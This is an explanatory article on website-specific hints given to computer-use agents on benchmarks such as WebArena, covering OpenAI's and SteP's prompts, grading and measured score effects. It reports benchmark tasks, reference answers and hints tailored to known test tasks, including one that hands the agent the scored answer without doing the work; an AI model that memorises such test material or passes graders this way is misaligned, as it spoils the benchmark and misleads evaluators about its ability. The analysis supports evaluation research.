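# Website-specific hints for computer-use agents: what they contain, how they are written, and whether they change benchmark scores

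## What are website-specific hints, and how are computer-use agents tested?

A computer-use agent is an AI model that carries out tasks in a browser or on a desktop by reading the screen, clicking and typing. A web agent works only in a browser. Researchers compare these agents on benchmarks, which are fixed collections of tasks with a method for grading the outcome. Some developers give their agent website-specific hints, which are written tips about the websites used in a benchmark.

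One task in WebArena, a widely used benchmark, takes place on a copy of a Reddit-like discussion site. The agent has to find whoever made the latest post on the Worcester forum and count that person's comments with more downvotes than upvotes. OpenAI's *CUA eval extra information* (2025), a note on how the company tested its Computer-Using Agent, includes this task with a tip that a user's posts and comments can be found at the site's address followed by "/user/" and the user's name. An agent with the tip can read the name off the forum and go straight to the right page, while an agent without it has to discover that the page exists, probably by clicking on the name.

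A website-specific hint is text that an agent receives before or during a task and that applies to one named site but would be useless or false on most others. There is no standard term for it. OpenAI uses "per website prompts" and "tips". *PlugMem* (2026), which presents a memory module for agents, refers to "domain-level instructions", and *cotomi Act* (Oyamada, Takeoka and colleagues, 2026) describes site-specific prompts that cover interface elements and navigation.

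### The agent's loop

*WebArena* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2023) describes the agent's work as a loop, which most web agents still follow. At each step the agent has the task in ordinary language, a view of the current page, and a record of what it has seen and done so far. From these it chooses one action. The website responds, and the agent repeats the loop with a view of the new page.

The view consists of the page's address, the open tabs and the content of the tab in front. That content can be a screenshot, the page's HTML code, or an accessibility tree, a condensed version of the code that lists each relevant element with its role, text and properties. In the tree, a shop's purchase button might appear as "[1582] Add to Cart", and the agent presses it by issuing "click [1582]". Other actions type text, scroll, switch tabs or open an address directly, and the last of these makes the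 Worcester tip so convenient. OpenAI's agent, which works from screenshots, has no command for opening an address and uses the browser's address bar instead.

The loop runs until the agent issues a stop action or runs out of steps, as *From Noisy Traces to Root Causes* (2026) describes for WebArena. OpenAI allowed up to 200 steps by default, while *ColorBrowserAgent* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) allowed 30. A hint that saves ten clicks presumably helps more under the tighter limit.

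Hints reach the model through the scaffold, which is the software around the model (prompts, tools, memory and the loop that runs the agent). OpenAI put a site's tips in the opening prompt. Wang and colleagues keep theirs in a separate store, and the scaffold looks them up as the agent navigates, partly by matching the page's address. Oyamada and colleagues give the model a search tool, and the model decides when to consult its stored notes.

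### Where the boundaries lie

A general prompt is the same whatever site the agent is on. In the system card for its model Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic contrasts its own general-purpose prompts with the website-specific prompts of many top-scoring systems. OpenAI used what it called "universal prompts" for the desktop benchmark OSWorld. Most of their content is general, such as the advice to copy and paste text when a typo seems likely, but they also contain the test machine's password, which is specific to that machine. The password gives the agent no information about how any program works, so it seems harmless to treat it as part of the set-up.

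Answer-format rules specify how an agent should write its answer so that the grader accepts it. In its map prompt, OpenAI told the agent to write distances as "5km", with no space before the unit. WebArena's strictest grading function accepts only an answer identical to the reference, so an agent that found the right distance could otherwise fail for including a space. The same prompt also contains a full website-specific hint, an explanation of which button opens the route planner. A reader who sees only the label "prompt" cannot tell which kind of help an agent received. In their comparison of agents, Oyamada and colleagues mark some systems "site" and their own "fmt", for format clarifications only.

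Some instructions fit neither label. *PlugMem* points out that WebArena's graders can mark a reasonable strategy as wrong because it breaks an unstated rule of the benchmark, as in a search for teeth-grinding mouth guards. Adding guidance about such rules fixed several failures, but someone shopping on a real site would have no use for that guidance.

A worked demonstration shows one task from start to finish, whereas a hint states something that holds across many tasks on the site. Zhou and colleagues put two worked examples in the prompt of every agent they tested. A written procedure falls between a demonstration and a hint. Oyamada and colleagues store what their system learns in three forms: the full trajectory (the recorded sequence of pages and actions), a script of steps, and a short summary. Their script for ordering a laptop in ServiceNow, a workplace software platform, has eight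 steps, from opening the service catalogue to copying the request number off the confirmation page. It counts as a hint because it names the menus of one site and can be reused for repeated orders. A full trajectory is closer to a demonstration, though an agent can extract the same facts from it.

A model can also learn about a site during training. Wang and colleagues contrast written tips with methods that train site knowledge into the model's parameters. *Structured Distillation of Web Agent Capabilities Enables Generalization* (2026), for example, lists WebArena as "in-domain" for its model, which trained in the same environment. Ordinary training probably has a similar but weaker effect. WebArena's GitLab, a site for hosting software projects, runs the real GitLab code, and a model that has read public GitLab documentation will know many of the menus. Deleting the hints doesn't remove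 this knowledge, so a model tested without hints may still know the site.

*WebChallenger* (2026) is harder to classify. Its agent explores all of a benchmark's websites before the test and starts every task with the memory it built from them. No person wrote a tip, and the agent's prompts are the same in every experiment. But any of that memory that is text about one site meets the definition of a hint, which doesn't depend on who or what wrote it.

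### The benchmarks

WebArena has 812 tasks on self-hosted websites, which are copies that researchers run on their own machines. The sites are a shop, the shop's administration panel, a forum, GitLab and a map, with an English Wikipedia for reference. Zhou and colleagues chose the kinds of site by going through about 200 examples from their own browser histories. They wrote the tasks as 241 templates with blanks to fill in, with about 3.3 tasks per template. For example, "Fork metaseq" and "Fork all repos from Facebook" come from one template (forking a project means making your own copy of it). A hint about the fork button would help with both, although the second takes far more repetition.

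A program grades the outcome of each task, regardless of the steps the agent took. If the task is to answer a question, the program compares the agent's answer with a reference answer by checking for an exact match, looking for required words, or having a language model judge whether the meaning matches. If the task is to change something, the program inspects the site afterwards. For example, if the agent had to ask on the New York forum whether one needs a car in the city, the program checks that the latest post is on that forum and contains the right words. Some tasks are deliberately impossible, such as finding a phone number that the shop does not publish, and the correct answer to these is "N/A".

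Oyamada and colleagues found that the grading wrongly passed or wrongly failed agents on a non-trivial fraction of tasks, and had three annotators check every one by hand. *WebArena Verified* audits all 812 tasks, repairs the graders and clarifies the instructions. In a test with one baseline agent, the repairs cut false negatives (correct work marked as failure) by about 11%.

WebVoyager and Online-Mind2Web send agents to live public websites instead. WebVoyager covers 15 sites, and its original grader was a language model that agreed with human judges 85.3% of the time, according to Steel.dev, a company that tracks benchmark results. In *An Illusion of Progress?*, Xue, Qi and colleagues (2025) doubted that WebVoyager measured much navigation. A crude agent they built, which only ran a Google search and opened a result, solved 51% of a sample of 100 WebVoyager tasks. The same agent scored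 22% on Online-Mind2Web, their own benchmark of 300 tasks on 136 sites. In their main tests, they started each agent on the right site, told it not to use Google, and had at least two people judge every attempt.

OSWorld tests agents on the whole desktop rather than only in a browser. It has 369 tasks across nine application domains, and OpenAI ran it on an Ubuntu virtual machine. In one task, the agent must reduce a photo's brightness. The equivalent of a website-specific hint would be a tip about one program, such as where to find the brightness control in an image editor.

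### Fixed sites and changing sites

WebArena runs each site in a software container that a tester can reset to the same starting state, so that results can be compared fairly over time. The same action in the same state always leads to the same page. A tip that is true today will therefore still be true at the next evaluation. It will also apply to many tasks, since WebArena has 812 tasks over half a dozen applications, or roughly 135 each. Wang and colleagues needed less than one person-day to assemble 52 tips for the benchmark, 18 of them for the administration panel. The same work would be much less useful on Online-Mind2Web, which has about two tasks per site.

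On the live web, a hint can also expire. Xue and colleagues drew 650 tasks from Mind2Web, an older collection that people had recorded on real sites, and found that 47% were invalid or had outdated reference solutions. Before running WebVoyager, OpenAI removed 35 broken tasks, and it warned that scores from different dates may not be comparable. These figures don't measure how often hints fail, but a redesign that makes a recorded solution obsolete would often break a tip about where to click too.

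How quickly a hint goes out of date must depend on its content. "Subreddit means forum on this site" could stay true through several redesigns, while a single redesign might change a button's internal identifier. *Enhancing Web Agents with a Hierarchical Memory Tree* (2026) offers some support for this. An agent that remembered page elements by description beat one that stored raw identifiers by 6.0% in the success rate of individual steps. However, the test moved the agents to different websites, which is a bigger change than a new layout on one site.

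### Success rate and hint uplift

The usual score is the success rate, the share of tasks that the grader marks as completed. The effect of hints on it is the hint uplift:

U = S with hints − S without hints

Suppose an agent completes 100 of 200 tasks without hints and 120 with them. Its success rate rises from 50% to 60%, so U is 10 percentage points. Papers often report such a gain in relative terms, as a 20% improvement, because 120 is 20% more than 100. For example, Wang and colleagues report that their agent beat the strongest earlier agent in their comparison by 15.38%. The scores were 71.2% and 61.7%, a difference of 9.5 points.

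Those 9.5 points don't measure hint uplift either, because the two agents differ in much besides their hints. To measure U, a tester has to change only the hints and keep the model, scaffold, step limit, tasks and grader the same. Published WebArena results seldom allow this comparison. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), a survey of agent systems, notes that most describe complete systems rather than controlled comparisons, and recommends reading a score as a property of the whole system.

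U can be negative, and it can combine gains on some tasks with losses on others. Zhou and colleagues ran GPT-4 with and without a one-sentence instruction to stop if a task seemed impossible. They called the instruction a "hint", although it is a general prompt by the definition used for website-specific hints. GPT-4 scored 11.70% with it and 14.41% without it, a difference of −2.71 points. The instruction raised success on the impossible tasks from 44.44% to 77.78%, but success on the achievable ones fell from 13.02% to 8.63%, as GPT-4 wrongly gave up on more than half of them.

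The 14.41% was the best score of any model when WebArena appeared in 2023. Five computer science students attempted one task from each of 170 templates and completed 78.24%. Half of their failures came from misreading the question or leaving work incomplete, so their score is not an upper limit. The highest published score on the full set appears to be 75.7%, which Oyamada and colleagues reported in May 2026 for an agent with format clarifications and no site hints. The agent scored 80.4% on the subset of tasks that people had also attempted. Oyamada and colleagues checked the grading by hand, so their results are not exactly comparable with other entries. In late November 2026, the public leaderboard at Steel.dev did not list their result. Its top entry was WebTactix, a multi-agent system, at 74.3%. That score excludes 13 tasks and would be 73.2% over all 812.

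None of the leaderboard's leading entries is listed with a model from the GPT-6 or Claude 5 generations, so the record is probably lower than what current models could achieve on these sites. Newer models have been tested on a successor benchmark, *WebArena-Pro* (Kerboua, Pesaran Zadeh and colleagues, 2026), which has 300 tasks on 20 self-hosted applications, each task with its own template. The two best agents, one running GPT 6.1 Sol and the other Claude Opus 5.5, each completed 62.3% of the tasks. Unfamiliar sites may explain part of the gap from WebArena's top scores, but the new benchmark also includes audio and video tasks, which WebArena never had.

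## What do the hints say?

In its January 2025 note on testing the Computer-Using Agent, OpenAI published an example prompt for each of five WebArena sites: the shop, the shop's administration panel, the forum, GitLab and the map. OpenAI said it wrote them to help where the agent lacked knowledge of these sites and to show it what form of answer each task requires. The idea came from *SteP* (2023), a web agent with hand-written instructions for the same benchmark.

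Each of the five prompts starts with the task, followed by the site's address, a statement that the site has everything the agent needs, and the starting page. It then gives tips for the site and a block of answer rules that is the same in every prompt. The block is about 200 words long, while the forum's three tips total about 50.

Each set of tips covers a whole site, so an agent receives some that are irrelevant to its task. The example task for GitLab is "Check out the most recent open issues", and the agent starts on a project's page. None of the nine GitLab tips explains how to list a project's issues. The closest one is about a button at the top of the screen that lists the user's own issues. An agent that followed it would leave the project and probably end up with the wrong list.

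### Seven kinds of tip

The five prompts contain 31 separate instructions, not counting the shared block or the second appearance of a tip repeated in the administration prompt. The instructions fall into seven kinds, though a few could fit more than one.

| Kind of tip | Number | Main effect |
|---|---|---|
| Navigation paths | 17 | Replace exploration |
| Interface quirks | 2 | Replace exploration |
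| Facts about the test environment | 2 | Replace exploration |
| Prohibitions | 1 | Replace exploration |
| Vocabulary | 2 | Settle an ambiguity |
| Readings of ambiguous tasks | 3 | Settle an ambiguity, and partly convey what the grader wants |
| Answer-format rules for one site | 4 | Convey what the grader wants |

### Tips that replace exploration

Most of the tips describe a route through the menus. In the shop, for example, past purchases are under My Account > My Orders. An agent could find that page by opening the account menu and reading the labels, so the tip saves a few steps and removes a chance for error. In *GEPA-Curator*, Yu, Lee and colleagues (2026) had one language model read another's attempts at tasks on four of the WebArena sites and revise the second model's instructions. The revised prompt for the shop includes the same path.

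Other routes are harder to guess. In the administration panel, the full list of customer reviews is under MARKETING > User Content > All Reviews, but the reviews grouped by product are under REPORTS > By Products. An agent that has found one of these pages may not look for the other. Adding a new size to a product is harder still. The agent has to find the product in the catalogue and use "Edit Configurations", but if the shop has never sold that size, the agent must first create it under STORES > Attributes > Product. Without the tip, the agent would probably discover this only partway through the task.

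A false navigation path can get into a prompt even though anyone with access to the site can check it. The GitLab prompt that Yu and colleagues published contains two tips about finding projects by software license. One is that GitLab has no such filter and the agent should not look for a license badge to click. The other is that the agent should click the license badge, which opens a list filtered by that license. At least one must be wrong, and an agent given both has to try them to find out which.

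Interface quirks are controls that respond in ways the agent would not expect. For example, the administration panel has a list of statuses, such as "Canceled" and "Closed", for filtering an order report. The list looks like a dropdown menu, but clicking a status only highlights it, and the list stays open. An agent that expects the list to close may treat the click as a miss and click again. OpenAI's agent would be especially prone to this because it works from screenshots and judges each action by what changes on the screen.

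The agent that Yu and colleagues tested reads HTML instead, and it has a similar problem with checkboxes. Selecting one often does not change the HTML the agent sees, so their GitLab prompt tells it to click once and assume the click worked. Whether an agent needs such a tip therefore depends on how it perceives the page as well as on the site.

Two of OpenAI's tips are facts about the test environment. One is that the agent's GitLab username is "byteblaze". WebArena logs the agent in automatically, but the username matters in some tasks about the user's own work. For example, when the task is to open the merge requests (proposed code changes) assigned to "me", WebArena's grader (Zhou et al.) checks that the page address contains "byteblaze". The agent could find the name in the profile menu, and a human assistant would already know it.

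The other fact is that the shop has been operating since 2022. The agent has to choose a start date for reports in some tasks that cover the shop's whole history, such as finding the customer with the most cancellations. A shop owner would know when the shop opened, but an agent without that fact could presumably enter a date many years back and get the same report.

These facts apply to fewer sites than a menu path does. WebArena's shop runs on Magento, Adobe's e-commerce software, and other Magento shops are likely to have a My Orders page too. But "byteblaze" is the right username only on this copy of GitLab. Some tips in the machine-written prompts are even narrower because they describe faults in the test copy. Yu and colleagues explain in their GitLab prompt that a "Not Found" page after the agent submits a form comes from a known redirect bug, and that GitLab has still created the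 new group or project. On a working site, the same tip could lead an agent to report success after a real failure.

OpenAI wrote only one site-specific prohibition. In the administration prompt, it told the agent not to export, download or open files because "It will not work." Without this warning, an agent could reasonably try to export a sales report to a spreadsheet, as a shop manager might, and waste several steps. Yu and colleagues told their agent never to use the search bar at the top of the administration panel, because it frequently causes an error that logs the agent out.

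### Tips that settle an ambiguity

Vocabulary tips match the words in a task to the words on the site. For example, some WebArena tasks use Reddit's word "subreddit", but the benchmark's forum site runs on Postmill, an open-source counterpart of Reddit, and its pages use the word "forums" instead. A capable model would probably make this connection without help.

The GitLab tip that "main" often means "master" is likely to matter more. Both are common names for a software project's principal branch, the version that developers treat as current. Without the tip, if a task asks about "main" and the project has only a "master", an agent that reads the task literally may conclude that it is impossible and answer "N/A".

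Three more tips cover ambiguous tasks. In the shop, an order counts as out for delivery (OpenAI wrote "out of delivery") if its status is "processing", though many shoppers would take "processing" to mean that the parcel had not left the warehouse. If a task asks for an email draft, the agent should give the text in its final message and not send the email. On the map, if a place name is not well known, the agent should look for the place of that name in Pittsburgh. This is a sensible default for WebArena, whose map covers only the northeastern United States and whose tasks often involve Pittsburgh.

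An agent could explore the shop and learn every order status without learning which one the task writer meant. A tip of this kind therefore also gives the agent information about what the grader accepts. The email tip does this most directly, because it specifies what the agent should leave undone and where to put the text.

Developers can also remove ambiguous tasks or reword them. *WONDERBREAD* (2024), a collection of human demonstrations on WebArena's sites, leaves them out. One excluded task asks for the email address of the customer who is "most unhappy" with a certain fleece, although several customers had given it one star. *WONDERBREAD* also excludes tasks that the site makes impossible, tasks with wrong reference answers and tasks that span several sites, which leaves 598 of WebArena's 812 tasks. *WebArena Verified* instead clarifies the wording of the tasks, so every agent gets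 the same clarification, whereas a hint in a developer's own prompt helps only that developer's agent.

### Tips about the form of the answer

Four of the six instructions in the map prompt are about how to write the answer. The agent should include "yes" or "no" if the question calls for it, give addresses in a set order, write phone numbers without a country code, and leave no space between a distance and its unit. The first instruction can affect whether a correct answer is accepted. For example, one WebArena task asks whether the agent can reach the social security office in Pittsburgh within an hour by car from Carnegie Mellon University. A program that looks for the word "yes" would reject "It takes 20 minutes", even though that would be a good reply to a person.

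How much such rules matter depends on the grader. *Surfer 2* (2025), a paper on another computer-use agent, reports that WebArena has 176 tasks whose grader checks for required words and only 45 that require an exact match. Advice to keep the answer short helps mainly with the 45, since extra words do no harm when the grader only checks for required ones. The rule about spaces can matter for both, because "5 km" does not contain the string "5km".

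The shared block at the end of every prompt requires a brief answer in a fixed format. The agent must write "Answer:" and the answer between two sets of backquotes, with no space after the colon and nothing else in the message. OpenAI warned the agent that otherwise "you get no reward at all!!!" WebArena's graders don't need the backquotes, so OpenAI probably included them so that its own software could extract the answer before passing it on.

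Some rules in the block are about behaviour rather than format. The agent should keep going if it has not found the answer, and should not ask the user questions. If it believes the task is impossible, it should answer "N/A". A similar "N/A" instruction made GPT-4 give up too readily in tests by Zhou and colleagues, and the rule to keep going may be meant to prevent that. The agent must also write 0 rather than "N/A" when a count is zero, which distinguishes "there are none" from "I cannot do this". The block counts as a general prompt because it is the same for every site, though much of it would be useless outside the benchmark.

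A different grader can make many of these rules unnecessary. *Surfer 2* replaces the string matching with five language-model judges that vote on whether an answer is right, and they can accept "5 km" for "5km". *WebArena Verified* converts dates, currencies and other common types of data to a standard form before comparing them. It still needs a format rule, but the rule is the same on every site. The agent fills in a short form with the type of task, the data it found and a status code. Separate codes for "not found" and "permission denied" replace the catch-all "N/A".

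Reviewers can also correct the grading afterwards. In *Auditing Web Agent Evaluation on WebArena-Lite* (2026), which examines agents on a smaller version of the benchmark, human reviewers check every failed attempt. They change a failure to a success only if the agent demonstrably met the task's requirements and the grader rejected the attempt because of formatting, an overly strict match or another documented fault. An incomplete answer remains a failure. With this kind of correction, an agent loses little without the format rules, but it still needs to navigate the site.

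### One task with the tips and without them

The example task for the administration panel is "What is the top-1 best-selling product in 2022". OpenAI did not publish a recording of its agent at work on it, but the tips and other researchers' records of the site allow a reconstruction. With the tips, the attempt would go roughly like this:

1. The agent starts on the panel's dashboard, which has a menu that includes REPORTS.
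2. One tip gives the general procedure for reports: choose a type under REPORTS, select the options and click "Show Report". The agent clicks REPORTS.
3. The tip does not name the right report. The agent has to pick "Bestsellers" from the menu that opens.
4. It enters January 1 and December 31, 2022, as the start and end dates. The tip about the shop's first year is not needed, because the task names the year.
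5. It clicks "Show Report" and reads the table on the screen, since it has been told not to export anything.
6. It compares the quantities and answers with the product's name alone, in the required format.

The clicks match two procedures in *WONDERBREAD*, which different students wrote for a closely related task about the best-selling brand in the first quarter of 2022. One student also advised scrolling through every row and keeping track of which brand has sold the most, which OpenAI's tips don't mention. An agent looking for a single product might need to do the same. The Bestsellers report lists the five top-selling products for an interval of time, according to *Product reports*, a page of Adobe's user guide for the software. If the agent leaves the report set to short intervals, sales of the year's best-selling product may be split across several rows.

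Without the tips, the agent still starts on the same dashboard, where the REPORTS link is visible. Adobe's public guide gives the full path as Reports > Products > Bestsellers, so a model that learned it in training could go straight to the report. WebArena also includes a copy of Adobe's documentation for merchants, but OpenAI's prompt lists only the panel's address.

But the dashboard also has two other places where an agent might look for the answer. *AgentOccam* (2024), a paper about another web agent, includes a text version of the page with a link labelled "Go to Advanced Reporting" in the middle of the screen. The dashboard also has a Bestsellers tab. In *world model for wa desc formatted*, a dataset of WebArena pages as text, the first two products under that tab are an exercise ball and a "Quest Lumaflex™ Band", each with a quantity of 6. The table has columns for product, price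 and quantity, but not date. An agent that copied the first row would have an answer within a step or two, but no evidence that it applied to 2022 and no reason to choose it over the second row.

*Agent Learning via Early Experience* (2025) uses a similar choice as a training example. The task is to find the three best-selling products of January 2023, starting from the product catalogue. The expert clicks REPORTS, while the alternatives include filtering the catalogue and returning to the dashboard. In their prompt for the same panel, Yu and colleagues tell the agent to open the full report rather than rely on dashboard summaries, which suggests their agent had relied on the summaries before.

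The tip about reports therefore gives the agent no information it could not have found itself, but makes it less likely to look in the wrong place. The tip would probably help a weak model more than a strong one on this task. The format rules affect the final answer. Without them, the agent might answer in a full sentence, which would pass a check for required words but fail an exact match. Even with them, the answer could fail an exact match because of a detail that no rule covers. If the right answer were the Lumaflex band, for example, the agent would have to include the trademark sign.

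### The prompts for OSWorld and WebVoyager

OpenAI gave the same agent much less help on the two other benchmarks in its note. For OSWorld, it wrote one set of seven tips for use across tasks. The tips include the machine's password and a login for an email account, list some disabled functions, and encourage or discourage certain behaviour. For instance, the agent should try to stay on a website that is already open when the task begins. If the task is infeasible, the agent should stop and say so, much as it answers "N/A" on WebArena.

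None of these tips describes any program's menus. The email login, like the machine's password, only gives the agent access, and a real user would also have to supply it.

For WebVoyager, OpenAI gave the agent only the benchmark's question. The agent therefore had tips for each site on WebArena, universal tips on OSWorld and no tips on WebVoyager.

### What the tips added to the score

OpenAI's *Computer-Using Agent* (2025), which announced the agent, reports scores of 58.1% on WebArena, 38.1% on OSWorld and 87.0% on WebVoyager. The agent did best on WebVoyager, where it had no tips, but OpenAI describes most of that benchmark's tasks as relatively simple, so the result doesn't show that tips are useless. WebVoyager scores are also hard to compare with one another, because an audit in *Emergence WebVoyager* found ambiguous tasks and differences in how testers ran the benchmark.

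OpenAI reported no WebArena run without the tips, so their contribution to the 58.1% score is unknown. OpenAI listed 57.1% as the previous best score for a web agent, so its own agent led by one percentage point, or about eight of the 812 tasks. Seventeen navigation paths and a set of format rules could plausibly account for that lead. A run without the tips would have measured only their combined effect, because the prompts contain both knowledge of the sites and rules about the answer. Separating the two would take at least one more run, with the format rules but no site tips.

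On OSWorld, OpenAI moved the dock, the bar of program icons, from the left side of the screen to the right and found that this improved performance slightly. It did not comment on the effect of its WebArena tips, which seem at least as likely to change the result.

The closest thing to a comparison is a small trial in the announcement, run on a live site rather than a benchmark. OpenAI asked the agent to find a London concert hall on Tagvenue, a site for hiring venues, and listed this as a task where the agent has a high success rate only with detailed hints on using the website. The agent succeeded in 8 of 10 attempts when the request included advice to check the site's filters section, and in 3 of 10 without it. But the more successful request also gave the exact hours of the booking, "from 9 am to 12 am", while the other gave only a starting time. OpenAI credits both changes, and the results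 don't show how much each one contributed.

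## How do people write hints for a benchmark?

Developers can write hints for a benchmark by starting from its list of tasks or from the agent's failures on them. *SteP* (October 2023, revised April 2024), a paper by four researchers at ASAPP Research, starts from the list of tasks. It gave OpenAI the idea for its WebArena prompts.

They first grouped WebArena's task templates, which they call intents, by what the agent has to do on the site. For example, finding how much a customer spent on a certain date and finding which size of picture frame the customer bought both require a search through past orders. For each group, they wrote a "policy", a prompt with instructions and examples for one kind of subtask.

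They wrote 14 policies: four for GitLab, three each for the shop and its administration panel, and two each for the forum and the map. The policy for searching past orders covers six templates, or 30 tasks. By the paper's count, the 14 policies cover at least 50 of 170 templates, or about 30%. The WebArena paper reports 241 templates, which would lower the share to about 20%.

Every policy opens with the same general text, which lists the actions available on a page, the names of all 14 policies and a sample call for each. Instructions specific to that policy follow. The policy for creating a GitLab project has only two such instructions, both about adding members, while the one for past orders has about a dozen.

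### How the policies work together

SteP keeps track of its policies in a stack, a list in which only the top item is active. *SteP* writes the stack as ⟨π₀ | π₁ | … | πᵢ⟩, where π₀ is the policy that started the task and πᵢ is the active one. At each step, the model reads the active policy's prompt and does one of three things:

- **Act on the page.** The agent clicks, types or scrolls. SteP adds the action, the model's reason for it and the resulting page to the active policy's history, and the stack stays the same.
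- **Call another policy.** SteP puts the new policy on top of the stack, which becomes ⟨π₀ | … | πᵢ | πᵢ₊₁⟩. The new policy starts with an empty history.
- **Finish.** SteP removes the active policy from the stack and adds its return value, if it has one, to the history of the policy below.

The paper illustrates this with the task of finding all commits (saved changes to code) that a user has made across all repositories (the projects that hold the code). It uses a policy called search_list, which goes through a list of any kind. The attempt would go roughly as follows:

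1. The stack starts with one copy of search_list, whose job is to go through the repositories.
2. The agent opens the first repository, and the model calls a second copy of search_list to go through its commits.
3. The second copy is now active. The agent scrolls through the commits, and the model picks out the user's.
4. The second copy finishes and returns those commits. The first copy becomes active again, with the result in its history but none of the pages that the agent read to get it.
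5. The agent moves to the next repository and repeats the process.
6. When no repositories are left, the first copy combines the results and finishes with the answer.

A fixed two-level plan could also handle this task, but SteP doesn't need a preset number of levels because any policy can call any other, including another copy of itself. The search_list policy is only an illustration. The WebArena set has a narrower policy, find_commits, which starts on one project's page.

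The stack also keeps prompts short, because each one contains the detailed instructions for only one policy. Passing control between policies takes extra calls to the model, but each call is smaller. Successful WebArena attempts used 22,700 tokens on average (a token is a word or part of one), compared with 52,000 when a single prompt of up to 8,000 tokens contained instructions for many subtasks.

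### What the policies say

Most of the instructions are similar in kind to OpenAI's tips, and some are the same tips. The policy for finding a forum user includes the advice that OpenAI later gave for the Worcester task, and the policy for customer reviews describes the same route to a product's reviews as OpenAI's tip.

Other instructions steer the agent away from a control that looks like the right one. In the administration panel, the policy for finding an order includes the line "You MUST use Filter to find orders instead of using the search bar". On the map, an agent looking for cafés near a library at Carnegie Mellon University has to search for the university by its full name and click on the result to centre the map there before searching for cafés. It needs the full name because, according to the policy, "the word CMU cannot be parsed by maps".

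Hand-written instructions can also be wrong. The policy for past orders says that the shop lists the newest orders first and that the "next" button leads to earlier dates. It then says that the "previous" button also leads to earlier dates, when it must lead to later ones. An agent can presumably work this out from the dates on the page, but if it followed the instruction, it could go through the order history in the wrong direction.

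Several instructions make sense only if their writer knew the test tasks. The policy for directions tells the agent how to type the name of the Social Security Administration office in Pittsburgh. The policy's sample call is the WebArena task about driving there from Carnegie Mellon. Someone writing a general guide to the map site would have no reason to single out that office.

The policy for past orders also includes an instruction to answer "N/A" when asked to change the delivery address on an order, because the agent cannot change it. A shopper would find it useful to know about this restriction. But the instruction also gives the agent the answer that is scored as correct for an impossible task, so the agent can pass without opening the order.

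### What the policies did for the score

The researchers compared SteP with two agents that each used a single prompt, made by joining the policies' instructions and examples. They limited one agent's prompt to 4,000 tokens and the other's to 8,000. In SteP, each policy had its own prompt of up to 4,000 tokens. The table gives the success rates of these three agents and of the strongest earlier agent in the paper, which another research group tested in 2023.

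| Site | Earlier agent | One prompt, 4,000 tokens | One prompt, 8,000 tokens | SteP, 14 policies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shop | 20% | 28% | 30% | 51% or 37% |
| Administration panel | 10% | 17% | 18% | 24% |
| Forum | 11% | 17% | 30% | 59% |
| GitLab | 14% | 20% | 23% | 32% |
| Map | 15% | 20% | 20% | 30% |
| All tasks | 15% | 20% | 23% | 33% |

The shop has two figures because the paper gives 51%, while the notes in the *SteP* code repository give 36.9%. The lower figure is almost certainly the right one for this run. The repository's figures for the other four sites match the paper's, and together with 36.9% for the shop they produce the overall result of 33.5%, or 272 of 812 tasks. With 51% for the shop, the total would be about 37%. (The paper's abstract gives 35.8%, apparently from an earlier run.)

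The rise from 15% to 33% doesn't isolate the effect of the policies, because the earlier agent ran on GPT-4 and SteP ran on the newer GPT-4 Turbo. The test set-up may also have differed. WebArena's forum limits an account to three posts an hour, and the repository's instructions include a 21-minute wait before each forum task. An agent tested without that wait could fail posting tasks because of the limit, even if it used the site correctly.

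The two single-prompt agents also ran on GPT-4 Turbo, so comparing them with SteP is fairer. But all three agents had hints, so the ten-point difference between 23% and 33% shows the gain from dividing the hints up. The paper has no WebArena run of GPT-4 Turbo without hints, so readers can't calculate how much the hints themselves raised the score. The amount of text probably differed too. SteP's fourteen prompts of up to 4,000 tokens each are unlikely to fit into 8,000 tokens, even after removing the opening they share, so the agent with the longer single prompt may have lacked some of SteP's instructions.

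*SteP* reports its largest gains on the shop and the forum, and attributes them to policies that cover a larger share of the templates there. Success on the forum nearly doubled, from 30% to 59%. The shop's gain is among the largest only if the 51% figure is right, because at 37% the shop gained seven points, fewer than GitLab or the map.

A dedicated policy did not guarantee success. In one GitLab template, the agent must find the user's latest issue with a certain keyword and check whether it is closed. The researchers wrote instructions for this case and used one such task as a sample call, yet SteP completed only 20% of the template's tasks. On a forum template for replying to a post, which had no policy of its own, SteP completed none of the tasks, while each of the two single-prompt agents completed 60%. SteP averaged three actions on those tasks, compared with 13.6 for the agent with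 the longer prompt, so it seems to have stopped too early.

### Why a longer prompt lost some tasks

Doubling the single prompt from 4,000 to 8,000 tokens added only three points overall, and the agent did worse on some templates. Success fell from 20% to zero on questions about the configuration of a past purchase, and from 60% to 40% on summaries of a product's main criticisms. Success also fell on two forum templates, one for upvoting a user's posts and one for creating a new forum.

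*SteP*'s explanation is that additional instructions make it harder for the model to pay attention to the relevant ones. With the longer prompt, an agent creating a forum also has to read advice about orders, reviews and driving directions. The abstract describes a related problem, "behavior leaks", in which instructions for one subtask affect the agent's behaviour in another.

This is plausible, and it was a good reason to divide the prompt, but the four drops are weak evidence for it. Each template has only about five tasks, so each drop amounts to a single task. The researchers also ran the model at a setting that lets its output vary between runs, so repeating the test could easily have changed a result by that much. On another forum template, posting a book review, the longer prompt raised success from 20% to 80%. The small overall gain is better evidence that extra text had diminishing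 returns.

### Examples and unfamiliar tasks

The researchers also tested SteP on MiniWoB++, a benchmark of small artificial web pages with tasks such as filling in a form or choosing a date. They wrote seven policies, took examples from ten demonstrations of six tasks, and tested the agent on 45 tasks. SteP completed 96% of its attempts, compared with 72% for a single prompt with examples.

Most of that gain depended on the examples. With instructions alone, SteP completed 65% of tasks and the single prompt 60%. Many MiniWoB++ pages have poorly labelled controls, and an example shows the model which control an instruction refers to. WebArena's pages have better labels, so instructions may matter more there, but the researchers did not test instructions and examples separately on that benchmark.

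On WebArena, the researchers wrote the policies from the benchmark's own templates and then scored the agent on the same benchmark. MiniWoB++ comes closer to a test on unfamiliar tasks, since 39 of its 45 tasks supplied no examples. Those 39 tasks were still not fully held out, because the researchers chose its seven policies to match subtasks that recur across the benchmark.

### The work it takes

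*SteP* lists the manual work as its first limitation. For each new kind of site, someone with domain knowledge has to identify the subtasks that many tasks share and write a prompt for each. The researchers hoped later systems would discover useful policies automatically, from experience or demonstrations.

Using separate policies takes extra time because control passes back and forth between them. A policy can also start without information it needs, and because it has no way to report what is missing to the policy that called it, the two can end up in an endless loop.

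Once someone has written the policies, though, other developers can reuse them. AgentOccam's developers, for example, added them to their own agent. Critics have objected that the policies fit WebArena too closely.

### Improving prompts by debugging

IBM's Computer Using Generalist Agent (CUGA) reached 61.7% on WebArena in February 2025, a month after OpenAI reported 58.1%. Its developers achieved this by repeatedly running the agent, analysing its failures and changing the system.

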